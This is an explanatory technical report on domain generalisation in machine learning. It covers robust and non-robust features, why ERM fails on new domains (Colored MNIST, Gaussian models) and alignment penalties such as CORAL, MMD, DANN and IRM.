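# Separating robust and non-robust features for domain generalisation

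## Domains, features and two meanings of "robust"

Domain generalisation is the machine-learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it works on a source it wasn't trained on. Researchers call each source a domain, or an environment. Photographs and sketches can be two domains, as can data from two hospitals or two cameras. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and others on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples. A classifier trained on past patients did not work on new ones, and collecting training data from each new patient was impractical. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros found around the same time that a classifier for pictures of people scored 99.6% on Caltech101, the dataset it was trained on, but 11.8% on another dataset, LabelMe.

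### The problem and the ordinary way to train

A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the problem as learning a predictor f that does well on a new domain, given one labelled dataset from each of several training domains. The learner sees no data from the test domain during training, not even unlabelled inputs. The related problem of domain adaptation is easier in this respect because the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test domain.

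Wildlife cameras make a good running example. Ecologists fix each camera in one spot to photograph passing animals, and a model has to name the species in each picture. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) uses the iWildCam dataset with 243 training cameras. Pictures from any one camera share nearly the same background. The input x is a picture, the label y is a species and the domain d is a camera. The ecologists want a model that still works on pictures from a new camera installed in another valley.

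A typical image classifier has two parts. The encoder φ turns an image x into a vector called the representation, which has 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The classifier head w, usually a single layer, turns that vector into a score for each species. The whole predictor is f(x) = w(φ(x)).

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It pools the pictures from all the training cameras and chooses φ and w so as to minimise the average loss

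(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of pictures and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is on one of them. The camera d appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose that one camera points at a dead tree and happens to photograph mostly gazelles. Relying on the tree then lowers the loss just as relying on the horns does, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the horns.

ERM is the baseline for every method in this field. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common test suite, they found that ERM is harder to beat than it looks. Doing better requires assuming that some part of the relation between pictures and species stays the same from the training cameras to the new one. Nobody can check this assumption in advance without test data. Methods differ in what they assume to be constant and how they estimate it.

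They also define success differently. Gao and colleagues treat cameras as random draws from a large population and measure the average error over that population. Other theorists want a guarantee that holds for every test domain in some set, even the worst one. A feature that helps at most new cameras but fails badly at a few can look good when judged by average error and bad when judged by the worst case.

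### Features that hold and features that do not

A feature is anything that can be computed from the input, such as how furry the animal looks, how green the background is, or one entry of the representation or a combination of several. A feature is robust if its relation to the label holds across domains, including domains outside the training set. In the strictest version of this definition, the probability of each species given the feature, P(y | feature), is the same at every camera, which is nearly true of a zebra's stripes.

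A non-robust feature predicts the label in the training domains, but its relation to the label changes in other domains. Many papers call such features "spurious" or "unstable". The dead tree is an example. Its link to gazelles is real in the training data, so it would also predict gazelles in validation pictures chosen at random from those data. It fails only at a camera that has a dead tree and no gazelles, or gazelles and no tree.

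### The adversarial meaning

The same two words have a second meaning, and it is the one many readers meet first. It comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define their terms for a single data distribution with labels y = +1 or −1. A feature f is a function from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

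E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the attacker may make to each input, from a permitted set Δ(x):

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) Both tests use the same distribution, so there is no second domain. The second test changes only the input, by a tiny amount in the least favourable direction.

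Features that are non-robust in this sense can generalise well to ordinary test data. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by slightly altering each training picture until a standard model classified it as another class, then relabelling it as that class. To a person, the whole new dataset looked mislabelled. A new model trained on it still reached good accuracy on the original, unaltered test set, so the faint patterns introduced by the alterations must carry real information about the classes. Later work disputes how much of adversarial vulnerability this explains, but the dispute does not change the definitions. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that do not directly use such features, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

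A background can be robust in the adversarial sense and non-robust in the domain sense. Turning a forest into a lake takes far more than an invisible change to the pixels, so a model that recognises a bird by the forest behind it can be hard to attack, but it fails when the same bird is shown on a lake. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, looked for this effect in twenty networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training). One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures in which 95% of the training birds stand on the matching background, land birds on land and water birds on water. When the background did not match, accuracy fell further than in ordinarily trained networks for all ten models whose training limited the total size of the attack (the ℓ2 norm), and for six of the ten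 whose training limited the largest change to any one value (the ℓ∞ norm). On a second dataset, ImageNet-9, one adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were replaced with ones from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

That evidence is indirect, since it concerns how much whole networks rely on backgrounds and doesn't measure γ for any single feature. Moayeri and colleagues also ran a more direct, if contrived, experiment. They tinted the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, slightly red for half the classes and slightly green for the other half, but gave a minority of images the opposite tint. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network withstood attack, as long as the test images kept the same tints. The tint therefore protected the network against attack, even though it would fail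 as a feature in any domain with other tints.

Making a model more resistant to attack does not always make it less robust across domains. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed linear classifiers on Gaussian features and found that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, they can still do so if the genuine feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. The experiments use synthetic data, so it is an open question how often real images meet these conditions. However often they do, a feature can have one kind of robustness without the other.

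Some papers mix the two vocabularies, which makes the literature harder to search. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) treats clean and attacked images as two domains and uses domain generalisation methods to find features that stay the same in both, but it still uses "robust" in the adversarial sense. From here on, this report uses "robust" alone in the domain sense and calls resistance to attack "adversarial robustness".

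### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues distinguish whether a feature is robust from whether it varies between domains. They ask whether each feature predicts the label and whether its distribution depends on the domain. They answer both questions in terms of statistical independence in the population of all domains, seen and unseen. Together, the answers give four kinds of feature, shown here with examples from the wildlife cameras.

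| | Independent of the domain d | Depends on the domain d |
|---|---|---|
| **Depends on the label y** | x_obj: the animal itself | x_d:robust: the habitat, such as savanna or forest |
| **Independent of the label y** | x_noise: which way the animal faces | x_d:spu: background details, such as two trees or three |

Given the two features in the upper row, those in the lower row add no information about y, so P(y | x) = P(y | x_obj, x_d:robust). Gao and colleagues call everything in the lower row non-robust. In the narrower usage above, only x_d:spu is non-robust, because x_noise does not predict the species at any camera.

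x_d:spu can predict the label in training even though it is independent of the label over all possible cameras, because the training set contains only some of them. Across a handful of cameras, the number of trees will by chance correlate with the local wildlife. Adding more cameras, rather than more pictures from the same ones, removes this correlation.

Habitat varies by camera, but it also helps predict the species at new cameras. Two of the cameras that Gao and colleagues show are in dry Kenyan savanna and a third is in a leafy Guatemalan forest, where wild elephants do not live. When the animal is blurred or half hidden, the habitat may be the best evidence in the picture. Medical images also have features that vary by domain, and only some of them help with diagnosis. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, the colour of the stain varies by hospital but is irrelevant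 to the diagnosis. The stage of the patients' cancers also varies by hospital, and it is associated with tissue features that help identify a tumour.

Real data fit the four cells only roughly. If elephants appear at some cameras and never at others, the distribution of pictures of the animal itself differs between cameras, so x_obj is not strictly independent of d. The test for robustness is also looser than the strict one given earlier, because it only requires the habitat to predict species over the whole population of cameras. Two savanna cameras may still record quite different mixtures of animals.

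### Why domain-invariant and robust are different properties

A feature is domain-invariant if its distribution is the same in every domain, regardless of how it relates to the label. Robustness concerns that relationship to the label. The habitat is robust, but its distribution varies between domains, so a model that discards every varying feature will discard it.

Gao and colleagues calculate the cost in a linear model where y is a number. Part of y comes from the animal and part from the habitat of the camera, with weights β_robust. The habitat varies between cameras with variance τ², and the picture shows it only through noise of variance σ². Write γ² = τ²/σ² for the ratio (this γ has nothing to do with the one in the adversarial definition). The best possible model cannot read the habitat perfectly, and this costs it an error of τ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²). A model that ignores every varying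 feature pays the full τ²‖β_robust‖². The difference,

τ²γ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²),

does not contain the number of training domains, so collecting more cameras never reduces it. At γ² = 10, the value in their simulations, ignoring the habitat makes this part of the error eleven times as large as it has to be.

In experiments on real data, discarding habitat information did less harm. Gao and colleagues cut the animals out of the iWildCam pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds during training. One version used any training background, which breaks the link between species and habitat. The other used only backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded that species, which roughly preserves the link. On unseen cameras, ERM scored 30.2 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all species equally. Pasting onto any background scored 34.7, and pasting selectively scored 36.5. In a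 similar experiment with recordings of birdsong, where background noises such as insect calls indicate the habitat, the three scores were 27.8, 33.7 and 37.8. Preserving the habitat link therefore added 1.8 points for the pictures and 4.1 for the recordings. But randomising the whole background still beat ERM by 4.5 and 5.9 points, so a crude method of encouraging invariance can help even when it discards useful information.

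A feature can also be invariant across the training domains and still fail on the test domain. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, imagine training domains in which every cat is black and every dog is white, and a test domain with white cats and black dogs. Colour has the same distribution in all the training domains, so a method that selects features for invariance will keep it, and the classifier will then fail on the test domain. They call colour in this example a "spurious invariant feature". If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in every domain, including the test domain. Only the relation between colour and label changes, so comparing the overall distributions of colour cannot detect the shift.

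Wang, Bai and colleagues assume, for their theory, that features with the same distribution in every domain are enough to determine the label. They acknowledge as a limitation that this leaves no role for features that vary between domains, such as habitat. Whether this matters depends on the data. Picture style may add little useful information when the domains are cartoons and photographs of the same seven kinds of object, but habitat adds a good deal when the domains are cameras in different ecosystems.

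Features don't come labelled as robust or non-robust, so a method has to infer the separation from the training domains. A staged method does this in successive steps that have different objectives or use different data, while a one-step method uses a single joint loss. For example, a staged method might first make the representations of different domains match, then decide which of the resulting features the classifier head should use.

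## Why non-robust features harm performance on new domains

ERM learns a non-robust feature because it lowers the training loss, but relying on that feature harms performance when its link to the label changes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a small artificial dataset built from the standard collection of handwritten digits, where one can calculate both effects.

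### Colour and shape in Colored MNIST

The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9). Arjovsky and colleagues label each picture accordingly, then flip the label with probability 0.25, so a classifier that sees only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. They then colour each digit red or green according to its final label, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain.

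| Classifier | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Training average | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Uses shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Choosing colour over shape gains 10 points in training and loses 65 at test.

A classifier could use both features, but adding shape would not help. Once the label is fixed, shape and colour are independent, so their contributions to the log-odds add. In the pooled training data, colour contributes ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 and shape only ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. Colour therefore determines the prediction whenever the two disagree, and the most accurate classifier on the pooled data makes exactly the same decisions as the colour classifier. More pictures from the same two domains would not change this.

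Real networks come close to these figures. ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Since shape and colour allow at most 85%, the network must have memorised some of the flipped labels, and its test score suggests that it did not rely on colour alone. A network that saw only grey versions of the pictures scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. It scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. ERM's low test score measures the whole predictor, so it does not show whether the encoder still computes shape.

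Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape is correct 75% of the time in both. This variation is the only sign in the training data that colour may be unreliable in a new domain, and ERM discards it by pooling the domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a regression example in which the error has no upper limit. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

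Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

The rule that holds in every domain predicts Y from X₁ alone. Least squares on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, X₂ gets a weight of 0.91 or 0.95, because X₂ is the better predictor in those domains. If a new domain fixes X₂ at a million, the prediction is wrong by more than 900,000.

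### The Gaussian model

Colored MNIST has one feature of each kind, whereas a representation may have thousands. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with any number of both. A label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, nature draws two vectors of features:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

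The features z_c are robust because their mean μ_c and variance σ_c² are the same in every domain, while z_e is non-robust because its mean μ_e and variance σ_e² depend on the domain e. The learner sees these features only through the input x = f(z_c, z_e). The function f is the same in every domain and never maps two different sets of features to the same input, so the features can in principle be recovered from x. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each training domain, so that any failure comes from having too few domains rather than too few examples.

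For two Gaussians with opposite means the log-odds of the label are linear in the features:

log [P(y = 1 | z) / P(y = −1 | z)] = log [η/(1 − η)] + (2/σ_c²) μ_c·z_c + (2/σ_e²) μ_e·z_e.

The first two terms hold in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues call a classifier that uses only these terms the optimal invariant predictor, and it has the lowest worst-case error when μ_e can change in any way. The third term is specific to one domain. Including it gives the most accurate classifier possible in that domain, but that classifier is wrong for other domains.

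The loss of accuracy in a new domain depends on two signal-to-noise ratios, a = ‖μ_c‖/σ_c for the robust features and b = ‖μ_e‖/σ_e for the non-robust features. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only the robust features has accuracy Φ(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A classifier that uses all the features has accuracy Φ(√(a² + b²)) in the domain for which its weights were chosen. For a = 1 and b = 2, these accuracies are 84.1% and 98.7%, but the second classifier's accuracy falls to 9.0% in a domain where μ_e has changed sign.

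Non-robust features can lower accuracy even if their correlation with the label disappears rather than reverses. If μ_e falls to zero in the new domain, these features carry no information about the label, but the same classifier still adds them to its score with their old weights. They contribute only noise, and accuracy is 67.3%.

### A lower bound for ERM

That calculation used weights fitted to a single domain. With several training domains, ERM has to find one set of weights for all of them, so non-robust features that conflict across domains might drop out. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on this effect. Its version of the model has r robust and d_s non-robust dimensions, equally common classes, and a linear f. The covariance of the non-robust features in each domain is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, so their variance no longer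 has to be the same in every direction. Each training domain has a matching test domain that differs only in the sign of the non-robust means.

Suppose there are at most d_s training domains, the robust features have variance σ₁² in each direction, and the fixed part of the non-robust covariance is σ₂² in each direction. Take any linear classifier with a weight vector of length one whose accuracy in every training domain is at least

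Φ(2‖μ₁‖ / min(σ₁, σ₂)),

where μ₁ is the mean of the robust features. By Theorem 4.2 of Chen and colleagues, this classifier errs at least half the time in every one of the test domains.

The proof splits the weights into β = (β₁, β₂), for the robust and the non-robust features. In a training domain with non-robust mean μ₂, the classifier's score in favour of the true label has mean β₁·μ₁ + β₂·μ₂. Its standard deviation is at least min(σ₁, σ₂), because β has length one. Accuracy is Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation, so a classifier above the threshold must have a mean of at least 2‖μ₁‖. The robust part β₁·μ₁ is at most ‖μ₁‖, so the non-robust part β₂·μ₂ is at least as large as the robust part. When μ₂ changes sign, the mean becomes β₁·μ₁ − β₂·μ₂, which is zero or less, so accuracy is at most one half.

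These steps do not depend on the number of training domains, but that number affects whether such an accurate classifier is likely to exist. If the non-robust means of the training domains are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as domains, there is a direction along which the non-robust features tend to indicate the correct label in every training domain. With more domains than dimensions, there may be no such direction.

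The accuracy condition carries most of the weight. Robust features alone reach at most Φ(‖μ₁‖/σ₁), which is below the threshold, so the theorem covers only classifiers that have already beaten every robust one on the training domains. It does not prove that ERM finds such a classifier. Chen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume so, since non-robust features usually far outnumber robust ones. If the class means have total length one, spread evenly over all d = r + d_s dimensions, then ‖μ₁‖ is about √(r/d), and the threshold sits just above 50% as long as σ₁ and σ₂ are large compared with that. (The paper states a faster rate, o(√(r/d)), than its own scaling gives, which is o(√r). For a fixed number of robust features the threshold still tends to 50%.)

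With ‖μ₁‖ = 0.1 and both σ's equal to 1, for example, robust features reach 54.0% accuracy and the threshold is 57.9%, which ERM could easily exceed by using other features. With ‖μ₁‖ = 1, they reach 84.1% and the threshold is 97.7%. The theorem would then not cover an ERM model with 95% training accuracy, though the model would still depend on non-robust features for any accuracy above 84.1%. The guarantee of failure is therefore informative mainly when the robust signal is weak. Chen and colleagues prove a related limit for IRM in the same model and give a staged algorithm that requires far fewer domains.

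### Learning features that predict nothing

In all these examples, the harmful feature predicts the label during training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn features unrelated to the label, and that these too cause failures on new domains. Such features are not "non-robust" in the sense used so far, because they don't help predict the label even in the training domains.

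The theoretical model builds each input from mutually perpendicular "core" and "background" features. In the training domain, each core feature's weight has the same sign as the label, while each background feature has a weight between 0 and 1 that is independent of the label. In the test domain, the core features behave the same way, but the background weights lie between −1 and 0. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) trains on the training-domain data by stochastic gradient descent, with its output weights fixed.

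Early in training many hidden units come to respond almost only to one class, because of small differences in their random starting weights. From then on, the update that such a unit receives along background feature j is proportional to

E[ (1{own class} − 1{other class}) · 1{unit active} · z_j ].

The unit is nearly inactive for one class, so the updates to its background weight come almost entirely from the other. These updates are positive on average, and the weight grows even with weight decay. If the unit were active equally often for both classes, their updates would cancel, since z_j has the same distribution in each. The growth also requires the background to have a non-zero average, which it has here because z_j is never negative in training. Each affected unit ends up responding to a sum of core and background features. When the background turns negative in the test domain, the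 sum falls, and the unit may become inactive and stop responding to its core features too. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training error tends to zero while the worst-case error on new domains does not. They also prove that a linear network avoids this problem, because its units are always active and the updates from the two classes cancel throughout training.

The Gaussian analyses above use linear classifiers and therefore cannot show this effect.

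Zhang and colleagues connect the theory to practice with an experiment on CLIP, a family of models that are pretrained on captioned images and perform unusually well on new domains. They used pretrained encoders as teachers and trained a student for each, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training image. They then fitted a linear classifier on each network's representation and tested the classifiers on eight datasets, including iWildCam and the multi-style dataset DomainNet. The students matched their teachers on familiar data but fell well behind on new domains. On the datasets based on ImageNet, the students closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the teachers, and they did worse on iWildCam and DomainNet.

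Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any in the teacher's representation should hurt teacher and student alike. This argument overlooks spurious correlations that the student could learn during its own training, even if the teacher is free of them. The student has to predict the teacher's features from pixels, and the background in the training images may also correlate with those features. For example, if the teacher has a feature that responds to cows, and most cows in the training images stand on grass, the student can reproduce that feature partly from the grass.

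The more direct evidence is suggestive. Units in the distilled networks respond more selectively to particular classes than units in untrained networks, as the theory requires, and they become less selective on new domains. When Zhang and colleagues padded CIFAR-10 images with red pixels unrelated to the label, visualisations of the learned features clearly changed colour. The same contamination appeared in simulations with other activation functions and optimisers. None of these results measures how much of the error on a real dataset comes from uncorrelated rather than correlated features, and the theorems cover only two classes and a single hidden layer.

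### Re-fitting non-robust features instead of dropping them

In the Colored MNIST test domain, predicting the label from colour using the relation learned in training gives the wrong answer 90% of the time. A classifier that relearns the relation in that domain can reach 90% accuracy by reversing it, compared with 75% from shape. The harm therefore comes from applying the old relation, and relearning it can avoid that harm, as can dropping colour.

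Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show that relearning is possible without any labels from the test domain. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, does need unlabelled inputs from that domain, which makes it a form of domain adaptation. It first learns a classifier on the robust features X_S. In the new domain this classifier gives every input a provisional label Ŷ, drawn at random with the probability that the classifier assigns to each class. A second classifier then learns to predict Ŷ from the non-robust features X_U. Many provisional labels are wrong, but their error rates are predictable. If ε₀ and ε₁ are the fractions of class 0 and class 1 that receive the right provisional label, then

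P(Y = 1 | X_U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

In Colored MNIST, the prediction from shape assigns the right class a probability of 0.75 three times out of four and 0.25 otherwise, so ε₀ = ε₁ = 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. In the test domain, only 10% of red digits belong to the high class, but 40% get the provisional label "high". The formula corrects the 40% to (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.1, the true proportion. The last step adds the log-odds from X_S and X_U and subtracts those of the label to avoid counting the class frequencies twice.

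Eastwood and colleagues prove that, given enough unlabelled data, this recovers the best possible classifier for the new domain under three conditions. First, the relation between X_S and the label must be the same in the new domain as in training. Second, X_S must be at least somewhat predictive of the label in the new domain; if it is only weakly predictive, ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 is close to zero and the correction needs much more data. Third, X_S and X_U must be independent given the label; otherwise the errors in the provisional labels would depend on X_U and the formula would not hold. The first classifier must also be well calibrated, which is hard to achieve with deep networks.

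On Colored MNIST, the method raised accuracy from 70.6% with robust features alone to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test data. On a synthetic dataset that violates the independence condition, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 88.6%, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. Gains on real pictures were smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points, depending on which style was held out. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, all the methods performed about equally once properly tuned. A common way to adapt an ERM model is to train it on its own provisional labels, but this left accuracy at 9.9% on one synthetic dataset and lowered it from 65.4% to 63.1% on the PACS sketches, so the provisional labels have to come from features that still predict the label in the new domain.

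In *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue more generally against removing what differs between domains. Suppose an encoder makes the joint distribution of representation and label identical in all training domains. The representation then carries the same amount of information about the label in every domain, which can be no more than the inputs of the least informative domain contain. If one wildlife camera is out of focus, the encoder has to discard details that the sharp cameras capture. Long and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable training loss rises by at least the sum of these differences in information between domains.

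Their second theorem compares an invariant representation Z with a richer one, Q, from which Z is computed. In the test domain, the lowest achievable loss with Z exceeds the lowest achievable loss with Q by at least I(Q; Y | Z), the information about the label that Q contains but Z does not. Achieving these losses requires the best classifier for the test domain, which nobody can choose without data from that domain. In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose Q contains shape and colour, and Z only shape. Colour adds about 0.41 bits of information about the label in the test domain, so the lowest achievable loss is lower with Q, as the theorem states. But the classifier that ERM fits on Q would have only 10% accuracy in the test domain.

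The theorem therefore supports keeping extra information when the classifier can be re-fitted, or when the information's relation to the label carries over to the new domain. Long and colleagues accept part of this in their own method, which models each class as a mixture of several Gaussians so that pictures of one class may look different in different domains. The method also shuffles the components of the representation that it identifies as likely to carry spurious correlations. With a ResNet-18 backbone, it beat the best of the competing methods they list by 0.2 to 0.5 points on PACS, Office-Home and the wildlife dataset Terra Incognita. It is hard to judge the value of domain-specific information from such small margins, especially when the method both keeps and suppresses it.

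### When dropping them helps and when it costs

The Gaussian model gives an exact break-even point. Suppose that the non-robust means in a new domain are t times their training value, with everything else unchanged. At t = 1 the correlation is intact, at 0 it has vanished and at −1 it has reversed. A classifier with the old weights then has accuracy Φ((a² + t·b²)/√(a² + b²)), against Φ(a) for robust features alone. Dropping the non-robust features helps exactly when

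t < a / (a + √(a² + b²)).

The right-hand side is always below one half. For a = 1 and b = 2 it is 0.31, so a classifier that cannot be re-fitted is still more accurate with the non-robust features than without them if they keep at least about a third of their training strength. Dropping them would reduce accuracy in any new domain where the correlation weakens only slightly.

The frequency of large changes also matters. Some future domains might resemble the Colored MNIST training average, where colour is 85% accurate, while the rest resemble the test domain, where it is 10% accurate. Colour then has higher average accuracy than shape only if more than 87% of future domains are of the first kind. Shape has higher worst-case accuracy however rare the second kind is.

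Unlabelled data from the new domain strengthen the case for keeping non-robust features, provided that the conditions given by Eastwood and colleagues roughly hold. Features that vary between domains but are robust, such as habitat, are worth keeping even without such data.

Nobody can know t without data from the new domain, and the training domains may be a poor guide to it. In Colored MNIST, the reliability of colour varies between 80% and 90% across the training domains. This variation shows that the relation is unstable, but not that the reliability will fall to 10% in the new domain.

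## Aligning all domains in one step

One-step alignment adds a penalty to the ERM loss. The encoder φ and the classifier head w together minimise

(average classification loss) + λ · (penalty),

where the penalty measures how much the training domains differ in some respect, and the weight λ sets how much that difference counts. At λ = 0 this is ERM. Several of the penalties come from domain adaptation. In domain generalisation the same formulas compare pairs of training domains, and all the data have labels.

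### Matching statistics: CORAL and MMD

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, matches covariances, which describe how much each entry of the representation varies and how the entries vary together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the penalty for two domains as

‖C₁ − C₂‖²_F / (4d²),

where C₁ and C₂ are the d × d covariance matrices of the representations and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. For a representation z in domain 1, which has n₁ examples with mean m₁, the gradient is

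(C₁ − C₂)(z − m₁) / (d²(n₁ − 1)).

Training moves z against this gradient, which does not depend on the labels. The encoder pulls z towards the mean in directions where domain 1 varies more than domain 2, and pushes it outwards where domain 1 varies less. The opposite happens to domain 2.

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use a version that also matches the means. It still misses other differences, for example between two tight clusters and one broad cloud with the same mean and covariance. Sun and Saenko point out that an encoder can also reach a penalty of zero by mapping every picture to a single point. Only the classification loss prevents this. They chose λ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. When they set λ to zero while adapting from shop photographs to webcam pictures, the distance between the covariances became at least 100 times as large, so ordinary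 fine-tuning alone did not bring the domains together.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole distributions. It uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity such as k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2s²), which implicitly turns each representation into a much longer vector. MMD is the distance between the two domains' averages of these long vectors, and its square needs only the kernel:

MMD² = E k(z, z′) + E k(u, u′) − 2 E k(z, u).

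Here z and z′ are independent draws from domain 1, and u and u′ from domain 2. With the Gaussian kernel above, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Minimising it moves each representation towards those of the other domain and away from those of its own. Points much further apart than s hardly affect each other, so distant domains stay unaligned if s is too small. With the simpler kernel z·z′, MMD compares only the means, while with (z·z′)² it compares second moments, which is close to what CORAL does.

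### Fooling a domain classifier: DANN and CDANN

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has a second classifier D, which tries to tell from the representation which domain a picture comes from. Training looks for

min over φ and w, max over D, of L_class(φ, w) − λ·L_dom(φ, D),

so D reduces its own loss L_dom while the encoder increases it. "Adversarial" refers to this contest inside the network and has nothing to do with attacks on inputs.

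A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier D makes this possible in a single pass of ordinary training. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) defines the layer by two incompatible equations, R(x) = x in the forward pass and dR/dx = −I in the backward pass. D therefore receives the representation unchanged, but the encoder receives the gradient of the domain loss with its sign flipped. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) explains that without the reversal, training would make the domains' features more dissimilar, because that would reduce the domain loss.

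If D is the best possible domain classifier and two domains supply equally many pictures, its loss is ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of representations. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, so in the ideal case DANN matches whole distributions. In practice, D may be too weak or adapt too slowly to changes in the encoder, and it can then fail to distinguish the domains even though their distributions still differ.

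Class-conditional DANN (CDANN) matches the distribution of φ(X) across domains separately for each label y. In effect, D receives the true label of each picture as an extra input. D then has to distinguish gazelles at one camera from gazelles at another, and the encoder receives a gradient only for differences within a class. If one camera records more gazelles than another, the label already gives D this information, so training does not push the encoder to remove it from φ(X).

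### Matching the best classifier: IRM

Invariant risk minimisation compares classifiers, and the distributions of the features are free to differ. Its practical form, IRMv1, uses the penalty

(1/K) Σₑ ‖∇_w Lₑ‖²,

where Lₑ is the classification loss in domain e and K is the number of training domains. If the head w is optimal in a domain, its gradient there is zero. The encoder's update comes from differentiating the penalty again, with respect to φ, and it changes the representation so that one head suits all the domains better.

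In Colored MNIST, suppose the representation is a single two-valued feature, either colour or shape, and the head assigns probability p to the label that the feature indicates. With log-loss, the gradient in domain e is p − pₑ, where pₑ is how often the feature is right in that domain. Colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so the best compromise is p = 0.85. The gradients are then +0.05 and −0.05, and the penalty is 0.0025. For shape, p = 0.75 fits both domains and the penalty is zero. But colour has the lower classification loss, 0.423 against 0.562, so shape has the lower total loss only if λ exceeds about 56.

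CORAL, MMD and DANN all penalise the difference in habitat distribution between a savanna camera and a forest camera, but IRM does not, provided that the same head is optimal for both cameras.

### What the penalties have in common

*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) connects these methods through the derivatives of each domain's loss with respect to the head. Here gₑ is the gradient in domain e, Hₑ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and ḡ and H̄ are their averages over the domains.

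| Method | Penalty, averaged over domains |
|---|---|
| IRMv1 | ‖gₑ‖² |
| Gradient matching | ‖gₑ − ḡ‖² |
| Hessian matching | ‖Hₑ − H̄‖²_F |

The IRMv1 penalty equals the gradient-matching penalty plus ‖ḡ‖². When the head minimises the ERM loss, ḡ is zero and the two penalties are equal.

The case for Hessian matching starts from a head w* that is optimal in every training domain. For a nearby head w, the extra loss in domain e is approximately

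½ (w − w*)ᵀ Hₑ (w − w*).

If the Hessians agree, moving away from w* raises the loss by about the same amount in every domain, so a head that is nearly optimal in one is nearly optimal in all. Chen, Si and colleagues show that the extra loss in a new domain exceeds that in training by at most ½δ times the largest difference between two Hessians, plus smaller terms, where δ is an upper bound on the squared distance from w*. When no shared optimum exists, the bound also depends on differences between the gradients, so they argue for matching both gradients and Hessians.

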